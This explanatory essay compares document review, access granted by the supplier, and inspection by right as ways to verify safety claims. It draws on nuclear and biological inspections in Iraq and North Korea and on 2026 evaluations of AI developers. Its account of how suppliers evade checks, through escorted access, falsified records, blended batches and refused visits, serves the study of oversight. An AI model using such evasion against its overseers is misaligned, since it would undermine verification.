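# Verifying safety claims: inspection on the supplier's premises versus review of documents

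## What it means to verify a claim, and the ways of checking

Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true when the party making it may have a reason to mislead. Governments have done this with weapons for decades, when one state promises to build no bombs and its neighbours want evidence that it is keeping the promise. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make claims that outsiders want to check in a similar way, for instance that a model is safe to release. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to test the safeguards on its AI agents. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters that the researchers worked under escort on devices that OpenAI issued and that "never left the premises".

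Working inside the building let the researchers see things that no outsider could. How much their visit could establish also depended on who decided which code, documents and people they would see. People often confuse being on site with being free to choose what to examine.

### Three ways of checking

Call the party whose claim is in question the supplier. It may be a state, a weapons plant or an AI developer.

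In a documentary review, the checker reads what the supplier has written, such as its declaration (the formal statement of what it has or does), accounts, test reports and written answers to questions, but never sees the thing being checked. Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies has not included even their private documents. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party assessments at the start of that year relied on public information and on products that anyone could use.

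Supplier-granted access goes further. The supplier lets the checker visit a site, examine a computer system or talk to staff, but it chooses what to open and can refuse or withdraw access. A guided factory tour is the simplest case. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that when AI developers did share non-public information with assessors, they could substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and whether it was published. The paper proposes audits that would rest on deep, secure access to non-public information and cover a developer's practices as well as its models.

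Inspection by right rests on a treaty, a resolution or a law that lets the inspector choose what to see. The best-known example is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its rules also illustrate how far a right of inspection can fall short of a free hand. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA (2022) sets out several grades of access:

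- On a routine inspection under the standard agreement, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have fixed beforehand, and may read the records that the state has to keep. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may carry out some visits unannounced.
- A special inspection can reach other places and other information. The agency must first consult the state, and it obtains the extra access in agreement with the state.
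- Complementary access exists only where a state has accepted a further agreement, the additional protocol. It lets inspectors visit certain locations selectively to make sure that no undeclared material is there, and others to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the state has reported.

The state must also agree to each inspector the agency proposes before the appointment takes effect.

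In practice, granted access and inspection by right differ by degree, and the difference lies in the consequences of refusal. A company that turns away an invited researcher has, at most, broken a contract, whereas a state that turns away an inspector with a treaty right has broken the treaty, and other states can treat the refusal itself as a finding.

### Where the evidence is, and who picks it

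The place of examination and the choice of evidence vary independently, and all four combinations occur.

| | The supplier chooses | The checker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **On the supplier's premises** | A guided visit, or escorted work on systems that the host has picked | A short-notice visit to a room that the inspector names |
| **Elsewhere** | A declaration or safety report that the supplier writes and sends | Satellite photographs, another country's customs files, a sample that the inspector took away to a laboratory |

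An inspector can spend a month on the supplier's premises and see only what the supplier selects, and an analyst working elsewhere can sometimes see what the supplier would rather hide. Soviet objections to on-site inspection had held up arms control during the Cold War, and when the first Soviet-American agreements came in the early 1970s, each side monitored the other from a distance with satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, known together as "national technical means". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes this history in its case for an international AI agency.

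The "voluntary offer" agreements that the recognised nuclear-weapon states have made with the IAEA are one example of a mixed case. The IAEA selects the plants to safeguard, but only from a list of eligible plants that the state supplies.

Location still matters because a supplier may show on its own premises what it would never send out, and an inspector there can follow a pipe through a wall or ask the operator why a gauge reads zero. But if inspectors may take nothing away, they cannot rerun an analysis six months later when a doubt arises, or give the raw data to a second expert who disagrees with them. Keeping everything on site therefore protects the supplier's secrets but makes it harder for others to check the inspector's work.

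### Correct and complete

Suppose a state declares that it owns 100 containers of plutonium, all in one store, each holding 1.6 kilograms. The declaration is correct if the containers hold what it lists, and complete if the state has no other plutonium. If every container holds 1.6 kilograms but the state keeps more plutonium in a second, undeclared store, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

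An inspector tests correctness by going from the list to the containers, and tests completeness by starting from other evidence, such as purchases abroad, heat from a building or traces of uranium on a wall, and checking whether the list accounts for it. The IAEA's stated objectives for states under comprehensive agreements follow this division. The agency looks for material that has gone missing from declared sites, for undeclared production at declared sites, and for undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole. It long concentrated on declared sites. After undeclared activities were discovered in some states, it began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its ability to check completeness, which led to the model additional protocol of 1997.

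Financial auditors draw the same distinction. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, treats "existence" (the recorded assets are real) and "completeness" (the accounts leave nothing out) as separate assertions by management in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes the IAEA's version as the starting point for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. The distinction matters there too, because a developer might report truthfully on every large training run it declares but omit another, and scrutinizing the declared runs would not reveal the missing one.

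### Why the supplier's own paper counts for less

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be harder to obtain if the claim were false. Suppose a state backs its declaration with a ledger that agrees with it on every line. The ledger is weak evidence for the declaration, because a dishonest state with competent record-keepers could produce one about as easily as an honest state could.

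A customs record from the country that sold the equipment differs from the supplier's own documents because someone else wrote it, for another purpose, and the supplier cannot amend it. A physical sample carries traces of what the plant did to the material, and these remain even if the supplier rewrites the logbook. A defector can point to something that appears on no list, which makes such accounts especially useful for checking completeness. None of these sources is beyond doubt. The supplier may steer an inspector towards a room with nothing incriminating in it, or fill the racks with dummy equipment. Defectors misremember, and some have reasons to exaggerate. But for a lie to survive, the supplier must now defeat several sources it does not control, and they must all err in the same direction.

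Auditors have turned this reasoning into rules. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. Watching a process shows the auditor only how it runs at that moment, and people may behave differently with an auditor in the room, as they may during any escorted visit.

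The supplier's documents are still necessary. A declaration commits the supplier to something definite that later discoveries can contradict. Without one, an inspector who finds a strange building has nothing to compare it with. The declaration also gives inspectors a list to sample from.

### What a random sample can catch

Inspectors rarely have time to open everything. If d of N declared items are false, and an inspector examines n of them at random and always recognises a false one, the chance of catching at least one is

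P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The lower term counts every sample that the inspector could draw. The upper term counts the samples that happen to contain only true items. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing every false item, and P is what remains.

Take the store of 100 containers again, and suppose the state has secretly emptied five. Five times 1.6 kilograms is 8 kilograms, the quantity of plutonium at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. The inspector opens 20 containers. The first empty one escapes with a chance of 80 in 100, because 80 containers stay shut. Given that, the second escapes with a chance of 79 in 99, and so on through all five:

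80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The inspector has about a 68% chance of finding at least one empty container after opening only a fifth of them. If all 20 are full, the odds that the store is honest roughly triple, because an honest store would always give this result and the cheating store would give it about 32% of the time. If the same five containers were still empty, a second, independent random visit would raise the overall chance of detection to about 90%.

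Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the IAEA's measure in these terms: the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. For planning, the agency works backwards. It sets the chance β of missing everything that it is prepared to accept, and uses the approximation

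n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where D is the smallest number of items that a thief would have to falsify to obtain the goal quantity. The approximation treats each false item as escaping with the same chance, 1 − n/N. The agency's usual levels aim at detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. For the store above, with D = 5, they mean opening 5, 13 and 37 containers.

A careful thief would take the same 8 kilograms by removing half the contents of ten containers instead of emptying five. A sample of 20 is then more likely to include at least one of the affected containers (about 90%), but a half-empty container is harder to recognise than an empty one. If the instrument detects the shortfall only half the time, and each reading is independent, the overall chance of detection falls to about 66%, slightly lower than if the thief had emptied five. This is why the IAEA distinguishes gross,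 partial and bias defects (most, some or a small fraction of the material missing) and divides a sample among instruments of different precision.

The formula also works only if the false items are on the list. If all 100 declared containers are full and the illicit plutonium is in the store in the hills, d is zero among the declared items, the fraction becomes C(100, n)/C(100, n), which is 1, and P is zero whether inspectors open 20 containers or all 100. Every declared item can therefore pass inspection while a secret programme exists, and only evidence from outside the list can reveal it.

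Something similar happens when an inspector samples documents. If the inspector compares ledger entries with the shipping notes behind them, and this exposes a false entry one time in ten, checking 20 entries gives about a 10% chance of catching the theft. Checking all 100 gives about 41%, still well below the chance from opening 20 containers. Even 41% is generous, because it assumes that each false entry has an independent chance of being exposed. A clerk who has made the notes agree with the ledger for one container has probably done so for the rest, in which case checking all 100 entries reveals little more than checking one. The PCAOB's rule is that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

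Inspectors can make a supplier's records harder to fake through the timing of their visits. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator files its operating data in a "mailbox" almost as events happen, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to figures before it knows which ones inspectors will compare with the material in the plant. The IAEA also inspects several plants at once, or nearly so, because a state could otherwise move material from one plant to fill gaps at another and have it counted twice.

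### Why suppliers resist

Many honest suppliers do not welcome on-site inspection, although it is much more informative than document review, and some of their reasons are good. Inspectors could learn military secrets at plants that serve a lawful military purpose, or trade secrets at commercial plants. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets. A detailed account of how a store is guarded, or of how a monitoring system failed, is also useful to a thief. AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside the company could carry proprietary information to rivals, as Soni and Mehraj noted.

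These reasons make a refusal hard to interpret, because a cheat can give the same ones. The usual compromise in nuclear inspection is managed access, in which inspectors and their hosts agree, at the state's request, on arrangements that shield sensitive things. The IAEA accepts three grounds for it: to stop the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed for credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Hosts and inspectors have often disagreed about how much can be shielded before that assurance fails.

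Arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way of detecting a harmful outcome before it occurs. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Some relevant facts are still physical, such as how many chips a data centre holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, including physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. If so, access matters more for AI than it did for uranium, because the technical methods for checking AI are weaker.

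The weapons cases come first, beginning with Iraq, followed by the AI companies. The weapons cases are older, and in several of them outsiders eventually learned enough about the supplier's actual holdings to judge the earlier checks. The AI assessments date from 2025 and 2026, and nobody outside the companies can yet judge most of them this way.

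## Iraq, 1980s to 2003: inspected sites, hidden programmes and disputed papers

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. A state that joins without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. Inspectors visited Iraq through the 1980s but did not detect its growing secret weapons programme, part of which was on the site they visited. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors back with much wider rights.

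### What inspectors could see at Tuwaitha

Before 1991, inspection started from Iraq's own declaration of its nuclear material and the buildings that held it. Iraq kept accounts of what came in and went out. Inspectors checked the accounts by counting and measuring the material, and cameras monitored it between visits. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, listed the main declared facilities: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. IAEA inspectors visited twice a year and went only to "strategic points" fixed beforehand.

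The system worked for the declared material. The most dangerous item was the reactors' highly enriched uranium fuel, which Iraq could have used in a bomb. Bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha by the time the first post-war team arrived in May 1991, but the inspectors soon found most of the declared material. Iraqi staff had buried the irradiated fuel in farmland pits at the height of the air raids, and they showed the inspectors where. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalled in an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory, that satellites had missed the move completely.

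But Iraq later admitted, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, that it had planned to divert all of the fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990 and turn it into metal for a weapon by April 1991. At two visits a year, the next inspection would have been due around May. Iraqi officials told the IAEA in August 1995 that the work was behind schedule when air raids stopped it in January 1991. An accurate count in November was therefore poor evidence about April, because Iraq knew roughly when the next count would come.

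The inspectors missed much more outside the declared buildings. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate its isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field. It was developing gas centrifuges for enrichment and had a weapons design programme. Some of this work went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, and some at places the IAEA had never visited. Scientists had also irradiated material in one of the inspected reactors and secretly separated plutonium from it. They recovered about five grams, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of IAEA reports. A bomb needs more than a thousand times as much.

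Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, gave American senators several reasons for the failure. The agency could make special inspections but had never made one at an undeclared location, because nobody had given it information that pointed to one (Blix 1991, *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*). It had about 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations. It also treated all states alike, so research reactors everywhere got two visits a year. Blix regretted this and thought that more frequent visits might have deterred Iraq.

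However, more frequent visits to the same rooms would not have found the calutrons, which were on no list.

### Searching without notice, 1991

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire, changed who chose the sites to be inspected. Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest. UNSCOM could also designate nuclear sites that Iraq had not declared. Inspectors could travel without notice, enter any site, copy records, and take samples out of the country for analysis.

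Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, denied that it had any nuclear material usable in weapons. A second, nine days later, admitted to a little more than the IAEA already knew. When the first inspectors reached Tuwaitha, they found that someone had stripped the suspect buildings, scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover traces, and burned records. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, they noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that made no sense for such a factory. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project, which had used calutrons, helped to interpret the inspectors' photographs.

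Aerial photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. In June the second team followed the discs to a military camp. Guards refused entry, and by the time Iraq gave way three days later the equipment had gone. Three days after that, the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. Guards stopped them again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it uncovered. The right of entry achieved little at the first camp because Iraq had time to move the evidence, but arriving unannounced at the second allowed the inspectors to photograph the equipment even though they were not let in.

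On 7 July, under threat of further Security Council action, Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still denied working on a weapon. In September, acting on intelligence, the sixth team entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found papers that Iraq had failed to clear out. Iraqi officials seized most of them by force and held them for about six hours. They later admitted that in that time they had removed the reports of the group working on the weapon. When the inspectors tried to leave with other documents, the Iraqis held them in a car park from 24 to 28 September. The team kept a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb. In mid-October Iraq acknowledged weapons research, and on 21 October it admitted that its Al Atheer plant served that work.

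Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, also credits the analysis of particles wiped from surfaces and painstaking study of Iraq's purchases abroad. Jacques Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and was defending its record, but his account fits the events of 1991, when Iraq admitted things mostly after inspectors had found them.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Biological weapons were harder to find by searching, because the equipment that grows anthrax also grows vaccines, yeast and animal feed. UNSCOM eventually had 79 sites under biological monitoring, 13 of them breweries, distilleries and dairies. Its inspectors had walked round Al Hakam, the plant where Iraq had made most of its anthrax, but Iraq called it an animal-feed factory. Iraq said its only military work on germs had been a research project with ten staff that produced ten papers.

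In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all the information it had and, according to FAS, tried to draw up a material balance of what Iraq had bought. As in nuclear accounting, whatever a country has imported must have been used, lost or destroyed, or must still be there. The revealing item was complex growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories culture bacteria. UNSCOM set out the figures in the report that the UN (1995) circulated in April.

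In 1988 Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium through an agency that also handled military purchases. It said the medium was for hospital diagnosis. By Iraq's own declarations, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so they could have used at most 1,000 kilograms in the four or five years for which the maker guaranteed the medium. Even if Iraq had understated their needs tenfold, about three-quarters of the shipment would have been left when the guarantee ran out.

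The packaging also suggested that the growth medium was not meant for hospitals. Hospitals buy medium in packets of a kilogram or less because it deteriorates soon after opening, but this medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The types ordered were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, and did not include those that hospitals use most.

UNSCOM found only 22 tonnes still in store, which left 17 missing. Iraq said that it had sent the 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. If so, Iraq had sent the provinces enough to supply the whole country for about 85 years, and had then made no attempt to replace the loss, although it had plenty left in store. Iraq produced delivery documents to support this account and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

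UNSCOM could do this because foreign sellers had their own records of Iraq's orders and could contradict its denials. For instance, Iraq denied having tried to buy virulent strains of anthrax, but the would-be supplier confirmed to UNSCOM that Iraq had tried. In the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June, UNSCOM reported that governments had sent it further documents supporting its conclusion. Iraq controlled only the figure for hospital use, and even that was evidence against it.

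The arithmetic could not show what had happened to the missing 17 tonnes of medium. UNSCOM claimed only a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of it to make biological weapons agents. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted an offensive programme that had produced agents in quantity, though it denied putting them into weapons. The evidence was probably not the only reason for the admission, because Iraq was also negotiating over sanctions. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had said in the spring that his government would take up the biological question in late June if it saw a prospect of sanctions being lifted.

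UNSCOM's experts read Iraq's draft declaration in July and strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for medium consumed and agent produced to explain the gap. Iraq submitted much the same account on 4 August as its "full, final and complete disclosure". Telling a supplier which total does not add up can therefore help it falsify its records.

### The defection and the chicken farm

On 7 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq evidently expected him to talk. It invited the inspectors back, blamed Kamel for hiding information, and on 17 August withdrew its disclosure of 4 August. It now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It later declared it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

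Rolf Ekéus, who headed UNSCOM, complained publicly on 20 August that Iraq had still not handed over a single document. An Iraqi general promptly asked him to stop at a farm on the way to his plane. In a locked chicken house there, his team found boxes holding well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and prohibited components. Most of the papers concerned nuclear work. In the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 11 October, UNSCOM told the Council that the find was one of its most significant breakthroughs in four years. It doubted that the collection was complete, since the files of the ministry and the headquarters that had run the programmes were missing.

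In June, UNSCOM had written that it was confident of having a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons, and that it had essentially finished accounting for the missiles. The new material forced it to revise both judgements by October. Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as a laboratory effort abandoned in 1988. In fact the work had continued until December 1990 and reached industrial scale, and Iraq had held enough of two ingredients to make more than 400 tonnes of VX. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed 83. Overstating the number by six concealed its use of missiles in undeclared tests and helped to hide that it was building its own engines.

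UNSCOM had made these mistakes despite having about as much access as an inspectorate could want. Its staff had carried out hundreds of inspections, mostly without notice, and had put cameras and tamper-proof tags on machinery. These measures worked well for checking current conduct. That spring and summer, inspectors used them to catch Iraq running machines it had been ordered to scrap and moving tagged equipment without permission. The measures worked less well for establishing what had happened in 1989 or 1990. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons itself in the summer of 1991, and inspectors who arrived later had to rely on papers and on the memories of officials who had orders to mislead them.

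Kamel's departure also made the nuclear investigation easier. Baute recalled that Iraq had tended to offer one "spokesperson" for each technical subject, but afterwards the inspectors could talk to everyone relevant. Iraq confirmed what the IAEA had believed for some time, that it had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya, in Baghdad's northern suburbs, and not at Tuwaitha as it had declared. By the late 1990s the agency had what it called a technically coherent picture of the nuclear programme, in which Iraq's declarations, the documents and the physical evidence agreed. UNSCOM never reached that point on germ weapons. In its final year it reported that it could not present a material balance for them because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (UN, 1999).

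### Four years without inspectors, and four months with them

Inspectors withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed out until November 2002. The IAEA continued only its safeguards visits. Once a year, according to an agency report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it checked that several tonnes of sealed uranium were still there. Inspectors making the same sort of check in the 1980s had missed the weapons programme.

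Other information did not make up for the lack of inspections. Commercial satellite images improved in those years, but Baute judged them far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was going on. Defectors still gave accounts, but nobody could check them on site. Without inspections, he wrote, pessimistic readings of unclear intelligence became more widely accepted.

In Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (2016), Blix recalled people asking in 2002 why Iraq had kept UNSCOM out of buildings unless it had something to hide. He thought there could be other reasons. Some UNSCOM teams had behaved aggressively, and he believed the CIA had effectively chosen the members of one early IAEA team. Saddam Hussein may also have feared, with some justification, that inspectors were helping his enemies to track him. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that CIA engineers working as UN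 technicians had installed spying equipment in Iraq. Inspectors need intelligence to find undeclared sites, but a host that believes they pass information back has a reason to refuse them access even if it is not hiding weapons.

The last round of inspections began in November 2002 under the IAEA and UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM and was led by Blix. On 7 December Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Blix told the Security Council in January that most of it reprinted earlier documents and that it seemed to contain no new evidence to settle the open questions. Iraq may have had little to add. It said it had already destroyed the weapons, but it had few records to prove this.

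UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at some 400 sites before the inspectors left in March 2003. According to a Newsweek article that the IAEA reprinted, the agency carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but that he needed more time to complete the investigation.

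ElBaradei also reported on papers, supplied by other governments, that purported to record a recent sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The sale was plausible because Iraq had admitted in 1991 to buying uranium there in earlier years. The IAEA obtained genuine correspondence from the government of Niger and compared its form, contents and signatures with those of the papers. The IAEA and outside experts concluded that the papers were not authentic. Like the records used in the growth-medium case, these papers came from outside Iraq's control. That protected them from tampering by Iraq but not by anyone else, so a checker who relies on third-party documents has to establish who wrote them.

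The American-led invasion began two weeks later. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, a large team that could move freely around the country and had access to captured officials, searched for the weapons. Its first leader was David Kay, who had been chief inspector on the mission that chased the convoy in 1991. "We were all wrong," he said of the pre-war estimates. The group's final report, which his successor Charles Duelfer delivered in autumn 2004, concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile that year.

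This vindicated the IAEA's finding of March 2003. UNMOVIC had been more guarded. It had found no sign of revived programmes, but it had a long list of chemical and biological items that Iraq could not account for. Many people outside the inspectorates took "unaccounted for" to mean "still in existence". The quantities were discrepancies in the records, partly because Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses or reliable documentation. Destroying them this way had helped Iraq to hide things in 1991, but by 2003 it made Iraq's essentially true claim to have disarmed impossible to prove.

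The nuclear inspectors had an easier task, because enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves traces, and because they started with a nearly complete account of the old programme. Even so, they had always avoided saying that nothing was left. In 1998 the IAEA distinguished between finding "no indication" of prohibited activity and establishing that there was none. Blix said in the 2016 interview that a negative cannot be proved, and that governments must ultimately decide whether to act as though a thorough search had found everything.

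### What the Additional Protocol added

When Blix addressed the senators in October 1991 he asked for three things: information from sources other than the inspected state, a right to go where that information led, and a Security Council willing to enforce the right. The model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gave the agency part of the first two. A state that accepts it takes on several further duties:

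- It describes every building on each nuclear site and says what the building is for, including those that hold no nuclear material. It also reports related research, uranium mining, and trade in specified equipment.
- It lets inspectors into any place on such a site, normally on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection.
- It lets them take environmental samples, including at places elsewhere in the country that the agency names. If it cannot give access to one of those, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighbouring locations or by other means.

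Baute argued that with such powers the IAEA would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right for Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see the building next door. It is less clear for Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared. The agency would have needed a reason to suspect the site before asking to visit, and Blix doubted that any intelligence service had concrete knowledge of the calutrons before 1991. The wider declaration helps a little, because leaving out a building makes the declaration false, and a photograph might reveal the omission.

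Member states trimmed the draft. Blix had wanted inspectors to enter countries without visas, as chemical weapons inspectors can, but member states did not agree. Enforcement stayed with the Security Council. The protocol is voluntary, and 144 countries had one in force at the end of 2025.

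## North Korea, South Africa and Iran: checking a nuclear declaration against samples and records

North Korea sent the IAEA its first nuclear declaration on 4 May 1992. The Additional Protocol would not exist for another five years, so the inspectors who checked the declaration had only the ordinary rights of access. Within about two months, they found signs that the declaration was incomplete by sampling the plutonium that North Korea showed them and the waste from making it.

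### One declared separation

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not come into force until April 1992. The declaration listed a nearly finished plant at Nyongbyon, the country's nuclear centre, under the name Radiochemical Laboratory. The plant was meant for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium. North Korea said it had done this there once, in 1990, with damaged fuel rods from a small experimental reactor. David Albright, an American physicist who follows nuclear programmes, put the declared quantity at roughly 100 grams, about an eightieth of the 8 kilograms the IAEA uses as its threshold for a bomb.

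Hans Blix visited North Korea in May 1992 and asked how the country's scientists had learned to separate plutonium. Officials told him that they had separated a few grams between 1975 and 1977, from fuel irradiated in a research reactor, and had then gone straight to building a reprocessing plant. Blix described the conversation to the Security Council in April 1993, in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published.

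Inspectors can sample the plutonium and the liquid waste that reprocessing produces. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier plutonium isotopes it contains. The separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste have the same mixture of isotopes as the fuel. If North Korea had reprocessed one batch of fuel once, the plutonium and the waste should have matched each other and the reactor's operating history.

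The samples did not match North Korea's declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) set out the differences. The plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel. It did not fit the waste either, and Blix told the Council that the two were "like two gloves which don't match". There should therefore have been other waste somewhere that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the declared waste. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, not just once.

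### Dating plutonium

Inspectors can tell whether plutonium was separated in one operation or several by working out when each sample was last purified. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate.

Let R be the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample for each atom of plutonium-241. After t years a fraction e^(−λt) of the original plutonium-241 is left, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3, or about 0.0485 a year. The rest has become americium. Dividing one by the other gives

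R = (1 − e^(−λt)) / e^(−λt) = e^(λt) − 1

and solving for the time since separation gives

t = ln(1 + R) / (ln 2 / 14.3)

The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which has a half-life of more than 400 years. Over a few years, this omission shifts the answer by only a few days.

Suppose an inspector takes two samples in mid-1992. In the first, the ratio R is 0.10. The logarithm of 1.10 is 0.0953, and dividing by 0.0485 gives about two years, which fits a separation in 1990. In the second, R is 0.157. The logarithm of 1.157 is 0.146, which gives about three years, so someone separated that plutonium in 1989, a year for which the declaration lists no separation. A third sample with a ratio of 0.05 would point to 1991. A 2% error in measuring the first ratio would move its date by about two weeks, so an inspector would not confuse separations a year apart.

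Blending the batches would hide this. If the operator had mixed the first two, with equal amounts of plutonium-241 from each, a sample of the mixture would have a ratio of about 0.129 and an apparent age of two and a half years, which is not the age of any batch. Inspectors can also take swipe samples by wiping a cloth over nearby surfaces and the inside of a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which staff handle plutonium. These samples help because a laboratory can examine specks of dust separately, and a speck that settled in 1989 still has the ratio of the 1989 batch.

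The date can also be wrong for an innocent reason. If a poor purification in 1990 had left one atom of americium for every twenty of plutonium-241, the batch would have had a ratio of 0.157 in 1992 and looked a year older than it was. Inspectors can test this explanation because other plutonium isotopes decay into uranium and give separate dates. A date that is too recent is harder to explain innocently, because only another chemical purification would remove the americium, and that would be an undeclared operation.

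Blix said the analysis could not establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

In a paper for a 1995 conference of NPT members, North Korea attributed the discrepancy to a calculation error by the IAEA and to solution from the 1975 experiment, which it said its scientists had poured into the waste tank. Plutonium from another reactor could have altered the composition of the waste. But it could not have altered the separated plutonium, which the agency had also found inconsistent with the declared history of the fuel.

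### Two sites at Nyongbyon

Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The plutonium for one bomb therefore leaves some 1,600 cubic metres of waste that has to be stored. Finding that waste was the best way to learn whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

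According to an account on a United Nations website, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that the declaration had omitted, both of a type used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had let two IAEA officials into one of them in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear. Photographs from its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of the other site from that autumn showed workers' efforts to bury what looked like a waste store. Earth covered it, the road had gone, and there were new trees and shrubs. Blix recognised the layout from the waste site at Tuwaitha.

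The September visit was ordinary supplier-granted access, and by itself it would have counted in North Korea's favour. The officials could report only on the floor they had walked across.

The IAEA first asked informally to go back, relying on an earlier invitation to see any site, listed or not. Blix thought North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection, which the agency had still never carried out at an undeclared site. After months of cables and meetings, the IAEA had no access. North Korea argued that the sites were military and objected that the request relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore evidence about where the waste might be. It also offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, provided they did not interfere with sampling.

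On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which needed North Korea's consent. If North Korea refused, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, could call on it to take an action without delay if the Board decided that the action was "essential and urgent" for verification. The Board did so on 25 February, after seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session. North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving a team during a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced it was leaving the NPT.

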